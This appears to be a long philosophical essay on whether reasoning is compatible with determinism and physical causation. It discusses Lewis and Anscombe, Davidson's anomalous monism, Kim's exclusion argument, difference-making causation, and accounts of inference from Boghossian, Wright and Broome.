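Lewis made a stronger argument when he asked how a ground for a belief could help to produce it. Being a ground is not enough, because people don't draw most of the conclusions that follow from what they think. Someone who thinks "this is glass" usually infers nothing further. Lewis concluded that one thought leads to another in the right way only if the thinker *sees* that the first is a ground for the second. Such seeing is an act of knowing, which he held must, in a sense, be determined only by what is known. He compared this to hearing, since a ringing in the ears is not hearing if a bad cold fully explains it. Lewis thought that a theory that fully explains people's thoughts without mentioning anything they know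 likewise leaves no room for reasoning. *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013), an essay on the revised chapter, likens such a theory to saying "I heard that everything we hear is produced by tinnitus."

The comparison with hearing works against Lewis in one respect. An account of how someone hears a church bell can be complete in terms of air, eardrums and nerves without showing that the person heard nothing, because it starts with the bell. A natural explanation discredits hearing only if it leaves out the thing heard. Likewise, a complete account of why Anna believes that the bridge is closed could begin with the closed bridge.

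Her inference is a harder case. "If the bridge is closed, I must take the ferry" and "the bridge is closed" together imply "I must take the ferry", but this implication is not an event and doesn't send out waves as a bell does. It is hard to see how it could affect what happens in a kitchen at nine in the morning. Lewis's difficulty is real here, but it isn't peculiar to naturalism. He believed that human reason comes from an eternal reason outside nature, and it is also hard to see how an implication could affect a mind outside nature.

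Lewis also denied that natural selection could have produced reason, because he thought it could improve an animal's responses but not turn them into insight. Someone who has often seen smoke and fire together expects fire when he sees smoke, and Lewis says this is only expectation until the person asks what connects the two. This useful distinction doesn't show that a process that began with responses could never lead to creatures that ask such questions. A critique published by Internet Infidels objects that Lewis misunderstood evolutionary explanations when he inferred that a process not designed to produce true beliefs can't produce rational ones.

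### Later assessments

Anscombe thought that Lewis's rewritten chapter was a real improvement and showed that he recognized how deep the problem was. But in 1981 she wrote that he had not explored his crucial idea of an act of knowing determined only by the thing known. She added that nobody yet had an answer to his question of how grounds are connected with "the actual occurrence of the belief".

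Anscombe was more severe in a 1985 talk, published in 2015 as *C. S. Lewis's Rewrite of Chapter III of Miracles*. According to Gregory Bassham's summary, which the philosopher Victor Reppert reproduced in *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (2017), she found the rewritten chapter full of confusions and one of its central phrases "damnably obscure". She compared a thinker to a printed book. The machinery that prints a book determines every word in it, but nobody concludes from this that its claims are false or badly argued.

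This shows that a mechanism can produce a well-argued text, but not that the mechanism reasoned. A reader of Reppert's post pointed out that the author played a large part in how the press was set up. The same press could print nonsense, and the argument in the book is good because somebody worked it out. Anna is in the author's position, so the question is whether an author's thinking could be as determined as the printing. Reppert himself objects that Anscombe separated the justification of a belief too sharply from its causes, and that most naturalists today would not follow her because they think reasons can be causes.

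Van Inwagen rejects the argument of Lewis's 1960 edition, even though he is a Christian who believes that determinism rules out free will. He objects that Lewis never establishes that beliefs in a purely natural world could not be based on reasoning. This seems right. Lewis showed that "caused" and "grounded" mean different things, but that difference in meaning doesn't prevent a belief from being both, just as an essay can be both printed and well argued.

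Lewis still has defenders. *An Overlooked Argument for God and Against Naturalism*, a recent restatement, argues that if blind physical processes cause our conclusions, then no belief is rationally inferred. It ends by saying that naturalism makes beliefs the result of "irrational processes", a confusion Lewis himself had corrected. A more careful essay from Pints with Jack (2023), a podcast and website about Lewis, answers a critic named Johnson, who holds that on some views grounds can be the ultimate explanation of thoughts even if naturalism is true. The essay replies that it isn't self-evident that these views supply genuine exceptions to Lewis's rule. It is reasonable to ask naturalists to show that they do, but Lewis claimed that there could be no exceptions, and doubts about the proposed ones don't establish that.

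### What self-refutation can establish

Claims can refute themselves in several ways. If Anna says aloud "I am not speaking", saying it makes it false, though it would have been true had she kept quiet. Someone who gave a good reason to believe "Nobody has a good reason to believe anything" would contradict himself, but the claim could still be true, as it was on Earth four billion years ago, when there was nobody to have reasons.

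Determinism might be true even if nobody could rationally believe it. To show that it is false, one has to add that people do reason, which is a safe premise because anyone who argues against it supplies evidence for it. But the argument that determinism is false and the argument that nobody could have good grounds for believing it both also require the premise that a determined belief can never rest on grounds. Neither Epicurus nor Lewis established that premise.

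Lewis objected to causes that operate independently of reasons, rather than to determinism itself. A random event in the brain is as independent of reasons as a determined one, so his argument, if sound, would count equally against a natural world that ran partly on chance. It would not count against the Stoics' view that a rational cause determines everything.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who took part in a 1969 rerun of the debate with Anscombe present, thought the argument could be made watertight. Lewisiana's *Notes to 'What Lewis really did to Miracles'* report that he relied on a proof by the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of a certain kind, if it includes enough arithmetic, has arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. But this result concerns what follows from a set of axioms, not what causes beliefs. Applying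 it to Anna requires the assumption that a determined mind amounts to a single consistent system of this kind, which is not part of determinism.

The charge is more effective against the passenger on the ferry, because he can't consistently offer Anna grounds for the claim that having grounds makes no important difference. He might reply that he is only borrowing her standards to show that they undermine themselves. Ancient skeptics made a similar move when they compared their arguments to a purgative that expels itself along with everything else. Anna can accept that the four premises lead to an absurd result and still ask which premise is wrong. She has better reason to doubt the third or the fourth than to give up the idea of a good reason, since she would need that idea to be persuaded by any of them.

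The exchange between Lewis and Anscombe leaves determinists with something to explain. Suppose one man infers from a dog's muzzle that it is dangerous, and another believes it is dangerous merely because he fears black dogs. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix both beliefs. Determinism alone doesn't explain what makes the first belief rest on a ground and the second not, yet a determinist who offers arguments for determinism assumes that there is such a difference. People who reject determinism need an explanation too, because an undetermined mind could also recite a good argument and believe its conclusion for some other reason.

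## Whether reasons can be causes when physics fixes the outcome

Anna has two reasons to take the ferry. The bridge is closed and she has to be across by noon for an appointment, and the café on board sells a cinnamon bun she likes. Suppose she goes only because of the appointment, though she knows about the bun and would enjoy it. She has both reasons and both support going, so neither of these facts distinguishes the reason she acts on from the other one. The same problem arises for belief in the case of the man who feared black dogs.

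The obvious answer is that one reason caused Anna to go and the other didn't. In the early 1960s many philosophers thought this answer was confused. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, so even a man's decision to propose would not be a cause of his kneeling. Donald Davidson did most to overturn this consensus with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

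### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson began with what he called a primary reason: a favorable attitude toward actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Anna wants to do whatever gets her across by noon, and she believes that taking the ferry will. Together these show what she saw in going. But a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Davidson concluded that acting for a reason also requires the reason to cause the action.

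He gave the example of someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive made him do it. Such a mistake is hard to understand if reasons only justify actions. The poisoner knows that he has both motives and can see what can be said for each, so his mistake must be about which one moved him.

A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's opponents, thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern. For example, when a driver nears a turn, knows he should signal, and raises his arm, the pattern shows that he is signaling. Davidson objected that this doesn't explain why the driver raised his arm, since he might have forgotten the turn and been waving to a friend.

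This argument challenges opponents of the causal view but doesn't prove them wrong. Davidson himself recommended the view "failing a satisfactory alternative", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* lists several philosophers who have tried to supply one. They could say, for instance, that Anna went for the sake of her appointment because that was her intention in going. But she also intends to have a bun at some point this week, so they would still have to explain what makes the first intention, rather than the second, the one with which she walked to the landing. It's hard to do that without saying that the first intention got her to walk.

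Melden also feared that if causes produce our actions, we are helpless victims of what happens inside us. Davidson thought this worry came from imagining that every cause needs someone to do the causing. Many causes have no agent behind them, including a person's own beliefs and desires. Anna's beliefs and desires don't push her toward the ferry against her will, because they include what she wants.

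H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré raised a harder objection. An ordinary causal claim implies that similar causes have similar effects, but if a man hands over his wallet because of a threat, it doesn't follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson answered that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events, and that law may describe them in different terms from the claim. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages, and Davidson thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one connecting hurricanes with catastrophes.

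### Anomalous monism

Davidson developed this answer into a theory of mind and body in "Mental Events" (1970). He called it anomalous monism. It is a monism because it allows only one kind of event, and anomalous because strict laws, which have no exceptions, don't apply to events under their mental descriptions. The argument has five steps:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them. The announcement caused Anna's belief, for example, and her decision caused her legs to move.
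2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers them both.
3. No strict law describes events in terms such as "believes" or "decides".
4. So the strict law that covers Anna's decision and the movement of her legs describes the decision in other terms, and these must be physical.
5. An event that has a physical description is a physical event, so Anna's decision is one.

Step 3 needs the most argument. Davidson's example of a psychological generalization is that someone who wants an acorn omelette will generally eat one if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one. We can't check in advance whether its conditions hold, as we can with a law of falling bodies. Adding detail won't turn it into a strict law, because a belief's effects depend on an unlimited range of the person's other beliefs and desires. Anna's belief about the bridge will lead her to go to the landing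 only if she also thinks that the ferry is running, that her appointment is today, and so on. To work out what she believes, we must also look for an interpretation on which her beliefs mostly make sense together, and physics imposes no such condition on rain. Davidson admitted that his argument for step 3 was not a proof.

Step 4 has a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson assumed physics could supply a closed system of strict laws and that no other science could. If the assumption is wrong, some description of the decision may still bring it under a strict law, but that description need not be physical.

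None of this makes Anna's decision less determined. Davidson held that no strict law covers an event described as a decision, but that the same event, given a suitable physical description, is as predictable in principle as any other. Van Inwagen's definition of determinism excludes laws about the voluntary behavior of rational agents, and if Davidson is right, no such laws are strict. Davidson later accepted that a strict law would have to describe the matter and forces in a region much larger than the person, which in Anna's case would include the tree that might fall through her roof.

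The absence of strict laws about decisions does not distinguish them from rain. Davidson pointed out that "a cool, cloudy day with rain in the afternoon" has only remote connections with the terms of precise physical laws, so no strict law is stated in terms of rain either. Weather terms are missing from such laws merely because they are too coarse, whereas descriptions of beliefs are missing because they are subject to standards of rationality. That difference may turn out to be important, but it concerns standards and would remain even if beliefs caused nothing.

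### Whether the mental description is idle

Suppose a paperweight falls off a shelf and cracks a tile. The paperweight was a wedding present, so a wedding present cracked the tile. But the tile cracked because the paperweight was heavy, and it would have cracked anyway if the owner had bought the paperweight herself. Critics of Davidson suspect that being a decision is like being a wedding present. On his theory, the event in Anna's brain caused her legs to move, and the strict law that covers the two events refers only to physical properties. The fact that the brain event was also a decision to take the ferry seems to have contributed nothing.

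Davidson first replied that only events are causes, not properties, and that an event causes what it does however anyone describes it. This is consistent with the rest of his theory but doesn't remove the worry. In the paperweight example, even if we agree that the falling object was the cause, we can still ask which facts about it mattered.

Davidson also appealed to supervenience, the dependence of mental properties on physical ones, which means that two events can't differ mentally unless they also differ physically. He argued that mental properties make a difference to what an event causes because a mental difference always brings a physical difference with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gets the dependence backward. Two shadows can't differ in shape unless something differs in the objects or the lighting, but it doesn't follow that a shadow's shape influences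 the hand that casts it.

His third reply concerned what people want explained. If someone asks Anna why she raised her hand and she says that brain activity made her muscles contract, they will be baffled. Only her wish to greet a friend makes the gesture intelligible as a greeting. The example resembles Anscombe's distinction between the physiologist's question and the sister's, and it shows that brain states can't replace reasons in everyday explanation. But a critic can accept this and still say that reasons are only an indispensable way of describing an event whose other properties caused the effect.

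### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher, gave this worry its best-known form. Let N be the exact state of Anna's nerve cells that realizes her belief that she must take the ferry, meaning the state that, that morning, amounts to her having the belief. Kim's argument can then be set out as follows:

1. Having the belief is not the same property as being in N, because Anna could have had the same belief with her nerve cells in a slightly different state.
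2. The belief supervenes on her physical state, so anyone physically just like Anna would share it.
3. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. In the case of Anna's legs moving, that cause is N, together with the condition of the rest of her body and her surroundings.
4. If a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.

Therefore Anna's belief doesn't cause her legs to move.

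The record of science supports premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) reports the argument that physicists have explained a great many physical events without ever having to bring in a separate mental cause. Their explanations still have gaps, but nothing suggests that a mental cause will fill them.

Premise 3 differs from determinism. In a deterministic world with nonphysical minds, the past might determine Anna's steps through a nonphysical cause. Philosophers also sometimes weaken the premise to allow physical causes that only make their effects probable, and then the same worry arises in a world that runs partly on chance. So if physics leaves no causal role for Anna's reasons, giving up determinism won't give them one.

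Premise 4 is meant to rule out a strange sort of coincidence. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, his death has two sufficient causes. This happens occasionally, but it would be odd if it happened every time anyone walked anywhere. In a passage from 1991 reproduced in *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*, Kim said that an event can have "at most one complete and independent causal explanation". The two shots are independent because one soldier could have fired without the other, but nobody physically just like Anna could be in N without having her belief. Her belief and N aren't independent in that way, so the oddity of constant coincidences like the shooting is poor evidence for premise 4.

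*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim took it for granted that there are mental causes and used the argument against the view that they are physical in their basis but irreducible. In effect he gave up premise 1. If Anna's belief simply is a state of her nerve cells, it causes whatever that state causes. Her reasons would then be among the physical causes, which would also answer the third premise of the parity argument, that causes operating without regard to reasons fully account for every determined event. But it becomes unclear what Anna shares with another passenger who has the same belief and a rather different brain.

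### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The other way to avoid the conclusion is to reject premise 4. Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a sufficient condition for an effect can be too specific to be its cause. In his example, as The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes it, a trainer has taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for her to peck, since everything scarlet is red. But she pecked because it was red, and it would be misleading to say that she pecked because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at a crimson target too. Yablo called a cause of this kind "proportional" to its effect, because it includes everything the effect required and nothing more.

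Yablo then suggested that a brain state is related to a belief as scarlet is to red. This is open to dispute, because scarlet is by definition a way of being red, but a firing pattern isn't by definition a way of believing something about a ferry. *Crimson brain, red mind* adds that two shades exclude each other in a way that mental and physical properties don't, and that mental properties don't form a series with physical ones as red does with its shades.

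Christian List and Peter Menzies kept the point about Sophie without relying on the comparison with colors. List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, define a cause as something that makes a difference. F makes a difference to G if both of these hold:

F □→ G

¬F □→ ¬G

The first line means that if F were present, G would be too, and the second that if F were absent, G would be too. To assess each line, we consider the possible situations where its first part is true that are most like the actual situation. These include situations that differ slightly from what happened, so the first line can be false even when F and G both occurred.

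Their example of a drug shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose that regular doses of 150 milligrams or more cure an illness, that lower doses don't, and that a patient who takes 150 recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because a patient on 100 would stay ill, and "exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because a patient on 200 would also recover. Only "at least 150 milligrams" passes both. In Sophie's case, red passes, but scarlet fails the second condition, since a target that wasn't scarlet might easily have been some other red.

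### Changing the neurons and changing the belief

The same test applies to Anna. Suppose first that a few hundred of her nerve cells had fired a thousandth of a second later, but that she had still believed she must take the ferry. She would have gone to the landing even without N, so N fails the second condition. Now suppose that she hadn't believed she must take the ferry, say because the radio had announced that the bridge was open. She would have driven. And in nearby situations in which she does have the belief, she goes to the landing. The belief therefore passes both conditions and made the difference to her going, even though N was sufficient for her to go.

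List and Menzies discuss an experiment with a similar structure. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. From these recordings, a computer program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 percent of the time, compared with about 12.5 percent for guessing. The program used average firing rates, which many different sequences of firing can produce, so its success supports the idea that the exact sequence often doesn't matter. The experiment can't show that the sequence never matters, because the program was wrong about a third of the time and the recordings alone don't settle whether the finer pattern was responsible for those errors.

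The test also helps answer the claim that the sound waves of a friend's phone call would have had the same effect on Anna's brain whatever the words meant. Anna would have reacted in the same way to a text message, a neighbor shouting over the fence, or a radio announcer with a heavy cold. These signals have very little in common physically, but she would take each of them to mean that the bridge is closed. Citing the exact sound waves as the cause is therefore too specific, just as citing scarlet was.

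The complete state of the world in 1900 is an even more extreme case. If one more grain of dust had been orbiting a star 500 light-years away that year, Anna would still have drawn the same conclusion this morning, because no effect of the grain could have reached her by then. The complete state of the world in 1900 therefore fails the second condition. If determinism is true, that state guarantees her conclusion, but only in the way that a complete inventory of a hardware store guarantees that the store has a hammer.

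Kim's answer was that the causation at issue is production, in which a cause brings its effect into being, and that this requires more than the effect's not happening without the cause. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means that the effect reliably follows, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill would produce his not getting pregnant. Their counterexample works against that definition, but Kim could have meant something else, such as a transfer of energy from one body to another. Perhaps only particles produce anything in that sense, but the parity argument would still need more, because its third premise is about what fully accounts for an event. A complete record of the energy that passed through Anna's nerves would not include the fact that she would still have gone if any of countless other firing patterns had realized her belief.

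### When the reply fails

Whether a belief passes the test depends on the facts about the person, and List and Menzies state exactly when it fails. Suppose Anna has a rare brain injury, so that a signal reaches her legs only if her nerve cells fire in pattern N. With any other pattern, she would stay seated at the table, just as convinced that she must take the ferry. If such other patterns could easily have occurred, the belief fails the first condition, and N is what made the difference, just as scarlet makes the difference for a pigeon trained to peck only at that shade.

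A belief can also fail to cause an action because the action would have happened without it. If Anna takes the ten o'clock ferry every morning out of habit, whatever the state of the bridge, her belief that she must take it today is a reason to go but doesn't cause her to go.

In an intermediate case, other patterns would stop her, as with the injury, but they are remote possibilities, so her belief takes the form of N in every situation close to the actual one. The belief and N then both pass the test and are causes. Premise 4 of Kim's argument, even when restated in terms of difference-making, is therefore true of some systems and false of others. The restated premise is true of an ordinary brain, where small changes to the neurons leave both the belief and the action in place, but it excludes the neural state as a cause instead of the belief.

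The test's result depends on which situations count as close. If the nearest alternative to N were a state in which Anna was asleep, she wouldn't have gone, and N would pass the second condition too. List and Menzies treat small changes to the neurons as the relevant alternatives, arguing that people generally expect a causal claim to survive minor changes in the circumstances. That seems reasonable for a healthy brain, though it makes the result depend partly on how people use the word "cause". Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, identifies two problems with their version of the test and proposes another, closer to Yablo's, which still allows causes above the level of physics.

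The test can also give the wrong answer about Anna's two reasons. Suppose she would have gone for the cinnamon bun if there had been no appointment. Then it is false that she would have stayed at home without the appointment, even though she went because of the appointment and the bun was only a backup. List and Menzies set aside cases with a backup cause. They can still show that physics doesn't stop reasons from being causes, but counterfactuals this simple can't always settle which of two reasons someone acted on, which was Davidson's original question.

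### Causes in the stomach

Kim's premises 2 to 4 are not specific to minds. A vast number of molecular arrangements can realize digestion, for example. Anna's blood sugar rises because she has digested her bread, and the exact positions of the molecules in her gut were sufficient for the rise. If premise 4 shows that her belief is causally idle, it seems to show the same of her digestion and of the rain that wets her street.

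The reply also works for all of them. If some molecules of starch were moved slightly, her body would still break the bread down and her blood sugar would still rise. If the enzymes were blocked, neither would happen. So digestion, rather than the exact arrangement of molecules, makes the difference to whether her blood sugar rises. Likewise, a shower of rain would still have wet the street if every drop had landed a centimeter to the left.

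A defender of parity has to treat digestion and belief alike, so either both are causes or neither is. A critic could object that premise 4 counts only against belief as a cause, because digestion is nothing more than its chemistry, whereas belief is something more. That wouldn't help the parity argument, because if digestion caused things and belief didn't, they would differ in what sort of event they are.

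If both are causes, the third premise of the parity argument loses its main support. The past and the laws fix Anna's walk, but her reasons may still have made the difference, so it doesn't follow that causes operating without regard to her reasons fully account for it. A defender of parity can no longer argue that physics leaves nothing for reasons to cause. But they can still argue that reasons are causes just as stomach enzymes are, and ask what else is supposed to make reasons special.

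Davidson answered that a reason is "a rational cause". Anna's belief that the bridge is closed, with her knowledge of the ferry, supports the conclusion that she must take the ferry, while a slice of bread raises her blood sugar without being a reason for the rise. However, a cause with the right sort of content can also have effects that aren't acts of reason. Suppose that Anna gets seasick easily, and the belief that she must take the ferry makes her feel sick before she boards. The belief meets both conditions for being a cause of her nausea, as it does for her walk to the landing. She would still have felt sick if her nerve cells had fired slightly differently, but not without the belief. The belief gives her a reason to put on her coat, but her nausea is only an effect of it.

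## Drawing a conclusion because of the premises

Anna's seasickness isn't a conclusion, because it isn't a belief. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when premises cause the belief they support, but in a strange way. Suppose Anna has a double who also hears that the bridge is closed, and who knows that if it is closed, she must take the ferry. Thinking of these two things together makes her dizzy, and the dizziness leaves her convinced that she must take the ferry.

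The double has the same premises and conclusion as Anna, and in both women the premises caused the conclusion. By List and Menzies's test, the premises may even have made the difference to the conclusion in both cases. But only Anna worked out that she must take the ferry.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The best-known example comes from Davidson, who had argued that someone acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. A climber wants to be rid of the second man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the movement, and the movement fulfilled it, but he didn't let go on purpose.

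Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* compares this case with that of a gunman whose shot misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired on purpose and his plan went wrong only afterwards, whereas the climber did nothing on purpose. Anna's double resembles the climber because she never began an inference that could go wrong.

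### The right sort of cause

Requiring premises to cause a conclusion directly would rule out the dizziness case, but Boghossian (2012) argues in *What is inference?* that this isn't enough. Some deviant causal chains are indirect. In an example he borrows from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and comes to believe that his shirt has a stain. But a habitual depressive may think "I am having so much fun" and immediately think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought leads directly to the second, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first.

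Having fun is no evidence of suffering, so one could add a requirement that the premises support the conclusion. But people often reason badly, and this requirement would rule out bad inferences, which are still inferences. It would also count some cases that aren't inferences. Suppose the double had no dizzy spells but had learned a jingle in which the ferry comes after the closed bridge. Her premises might then bring up the conclusion as the first line of a song brings up the second.

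The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that wants and beliefs cause actions in some characteristic way, which neurophysiologists can discover. Keil objects that the distinction between normal and deviant causal chains isn't a physical one. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which are just the effects nobody wanted and don't form a physical kind. A physiologist who examined Anna and her double would find two different processes, but would already need to know which woman was reasoning to label one of them normal.

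Keil's objection is sound but limited. Physics has no word for umbrellas either, yet nobody concludes that an umbrella involves something beyond its materials and what people do with it. Davidson himself wrote that the cause must work "in the right way" and thought it hopeless to specify this further.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

To explain what the double lacks, Boghossian builds on a remark by the German logician Gottlob Frege. He proposes that to infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and draw it because of that. He calls this the taking condition. Anna meets it but her double doesn't, because the double's conclusion came from the spell rather than from any view about what her premises support.

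The condition allows for mistakes, because people can take premises to support a conclusion that the premises don't support. It also explains how a mathematician's reasoning can differ from a scientist's. The mathematician takes the premises to guarantee the conclusion, while the scientist may take them only to make it probable. If someone points out that the argument makes its conclusion probable but doesn't guarantee it, the mathematician should worry, but the scientist may not mind.

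Boghossian also considers someone who claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, without knowing the proof. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem is true, so the inference could not lead from truth to falsehood. Still, it seems impossible to make this inference. The taking condition explains why, since hardly anyone can, without a proof, take the axioms to support the theorem.

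None of this rules out deviant causal chains, as Boghossian admits in a footnote. Suppose the double does notice that her premises support the conclusion, but noticing this makes her dizzy, and the dizziness makes her believe the conclusion. Her taking the premises to support the conclusion then causes her belief, but only through the dizziness. The taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way, so Boghossian has found at most one ingredient of inference.

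### The tortoise's notebook

It is natural to think that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, namely that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), gives a reason to be careful here. His characters discuss a step from Euclid, but Anna's inference will do as well:

(A) If the bridge is closed, I must take the ferry.

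(B) The bridge is closed.

(Z) I must take the ferry.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to accept one more claim:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise gladly accepts C, has Achilles write it down, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles therefore asks for another:

(D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

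The Tortoise accepts that premise too. When Achilles protests that logic would now force him to accept the conclusion, the Tortoise tells Achilles to write this down as another premise. Months later they have reached step one thousand and one, and several million steps remain.

Each new line in the notebook gives the Tortoise another premise, but he still has to reason from it. If Anna's taking her premises to support her conclusion were one more premise, she would also need to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end. Since people do finish inferences, taking premises to support a conclusion must be something other than accepting another premise. The regress doesn't depend on determinism, because it would also arise if thoughts were undetermined.

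Perhaps Anna relies on the belief as background, without reasoning from it. Boghossian replies that a premise differs from a background belief because the thinker bases the conclusion on the premise, and basing one belief on another is what he set out to explain.

The belief also seems too sophisticated for some reasoners. In Boghossian's example, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees his friend Drew's bicycle against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke is surely reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise or of one claim following from another. Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, accepted a demanding condition that he used to exclude machines, holding that a robot cannot reason unless it can ask whether its beliefs are consistent and adjust them accordingly. A pocket calculator rightly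 fails this test, but Luke may fail it too.

An intuition that the premises support the conclusion might explain Anna's inference better than a belief would. It would strike her that the conclusion follows. An intuition can persist against a person's better judgment. For example, there still seem to be more whole numbers than even numbers, even to people who have learned that there aren't. An intuition also needs no justification of its own, and it isn't a premise. Boghossian still doubts that it could explain why Anna is entitled to her conclusion, because she would have to get from "it seems that this follows" to the conclusion, and that looks like another inference. The double could also have the intuition and become dizzy because of it. The proposal can't be applied to the child and the dog until someone specifies how much a creature must understand before anything can seem to follow.

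### Following a rule

Boghossian prefers to say that people follow rules when they reason. Suppose someone has made it a rule to answer any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. When such an email comes in, they treat its arrival as a reason to reply. Likewise, if Anna follows the rule *modus ponens*, which permits concluding q from p and "if p, then q", then following it includes taking her premises as a reason for her conclusion.

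This also fits the range of subjects people can reason about. If Anna is told that if something is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, it has no Cauchy surface, and that a certain x is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, she can conclude that x has no Cauchy surface without knowing what either term means. It would be strange if she had learned this inference and the one about the ferry separately.

But the rule about email applies to every email, and someone who follows it must apply it to the one that has just arrived. It is natural to say that they know the rule, see that this email needs an answer, and infer that they should answer it now. So if every inference consists in following a rule, and following a rule always takes an inference, nobody can make a first inference.

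Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, shows how hard it is to escape this second regress. Suppose some state of Anna's mind or brain authorizes her inference. If the state is general, like *modus ponens*, something must connect it to the ferry. If it concerns only the ferry, Anna needs a different state for each of the countless inferences she can make, and she must get each one from something more general. Either way, she needs another inference. Making these steps unconscious doesn't help, because an unconscious mechanism can't finish an endless task either.

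Boghossian concludes that we can't analyze rule-following in other terms and should accept it as basic. He adds that reasoning may then be as hard as consciousness to fit into a naturalistic picture of the world. His view gives the right answer about Anna and her double, since only one of them was following a rule. But it doesn't help us tell whether a dog or a calculator follows one.

### Reasoning without the taking

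Wright draws the opposite lesson. He argues that a thinker must at some point move from one state to another that fits it without anything in the thinker registering the fit. Since such moves have to occur anyway, he sees no good reason to deny that some inferences are among them. Boghossian later partly agreed, granting that quick everyday inferences, such as concluding from last night's rain that the streets are wet, seem to involve no separate state of taking the premises to support the conclusion.

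Wright replaces the taking condition with what he calls the Simple Proposal. A thinker infers q from certain premises if they accept the premises and move to accepting q for the reason that they accept the premises. This must be their whole reason, so someone who comes to believe in God partly because belief is the safer bet, as the French philosopher Pascal recommended, has not inferred that God exists.

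The proposal allows for Luke, who can believe something for a reason without having the concept of a reason. Wright thinks a smart dog can act for reasons too. He leaves open whether the dog infers anything, which depends on whether it has beliefs that combine the way Luke's do. A calculator that displays "125" probably doesn't even accept anything, because it does nothing else that depends on 125 being the sum.

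Wright also explains how *modus ponens* can govern Anna's thinking without her consulting it. He compares it with the principle that people should do what they believe will satisfy their desires, unless something overrides this. Nobody needs to adopt that principle as a policy. If a creature was free to act but regularly failed to do what its supposed beliefs and desires made sensible, we would have no grounds for crediting it with them. Similarly, if a tortoise never inferred q from "if p, then q" and p, we would have to doubt that it accepted "if p, then q".

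This answer to Carroll is attractive, but it works for patterns of thought rather than single episodes. The double may reason well for the rest of the day, and that general competence makes her a thinker, but it doesn't make her dizzy spell an inference. Wright's verdict on the spell has to rest on the words "for the reason that", and he says he has no further account of them.

He also mentions a difficulty about bad habits of reasoning. Some people regularly argue, "If the bridge is closed, I must take the ferry. The bridge isn't closed, so I don't have to take the ferry." This doesn't follow, since they might have to take the ferry for some other reason, such as a flat tire. People who argue this way are reasoning, but someone surely doesn't have to be prone to this mistake to have beliefs.

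### A conclusion that seems right

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, tries to explain rule-following without assuming inference or reasons. He starts from dispositions, the ways a person would act in various circumstances. Boghossian had dismissed them, arguing that a mere disposition to believe a conclusion after believing the premises looks like ordinary causation. Broome replies that whether it does depends on the disposition.

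If someone asks you to pick a number at random, you may be disposed to say "125". If someone asks you for 68 + 57, you are probably disposed to say "125" as well, but this time your answer seems right to you relative to the rule of addition. Broome suggests that to follow a rule is to act on a double disposition, both to do a certain thing and for doing it to seem right relative to the rule.

An answer can seem right to you without your having any particular feeling, just as a journey can seem normal without one. But you must recognize that you could be wrong, and be disposed to give up the answer if you check it and it no longer seems right. Someone who says that nine sixes are 54 can check by taking 6 from 60, whereas someone who picks a number at random has nothing to check. Broome thinks that being disposed to believe the conclusion, and for this to seem right, amounts to taking the premises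 to support it. On his view, Anna therefore meets Boghossian's condition without an extra belief, so the regress doesn't start.

Luke passes Broome's test too. Broome compares reasoning to the game of not stepping on the lines in the pavement. A child playing it will think it wrong to land on a line, even if she doesn't suppose there is any reason to avoid the lines. The dog is a harder case because, even if it hesitates and sniffs again, it could be looking for new information rather than checking a step it has taken.

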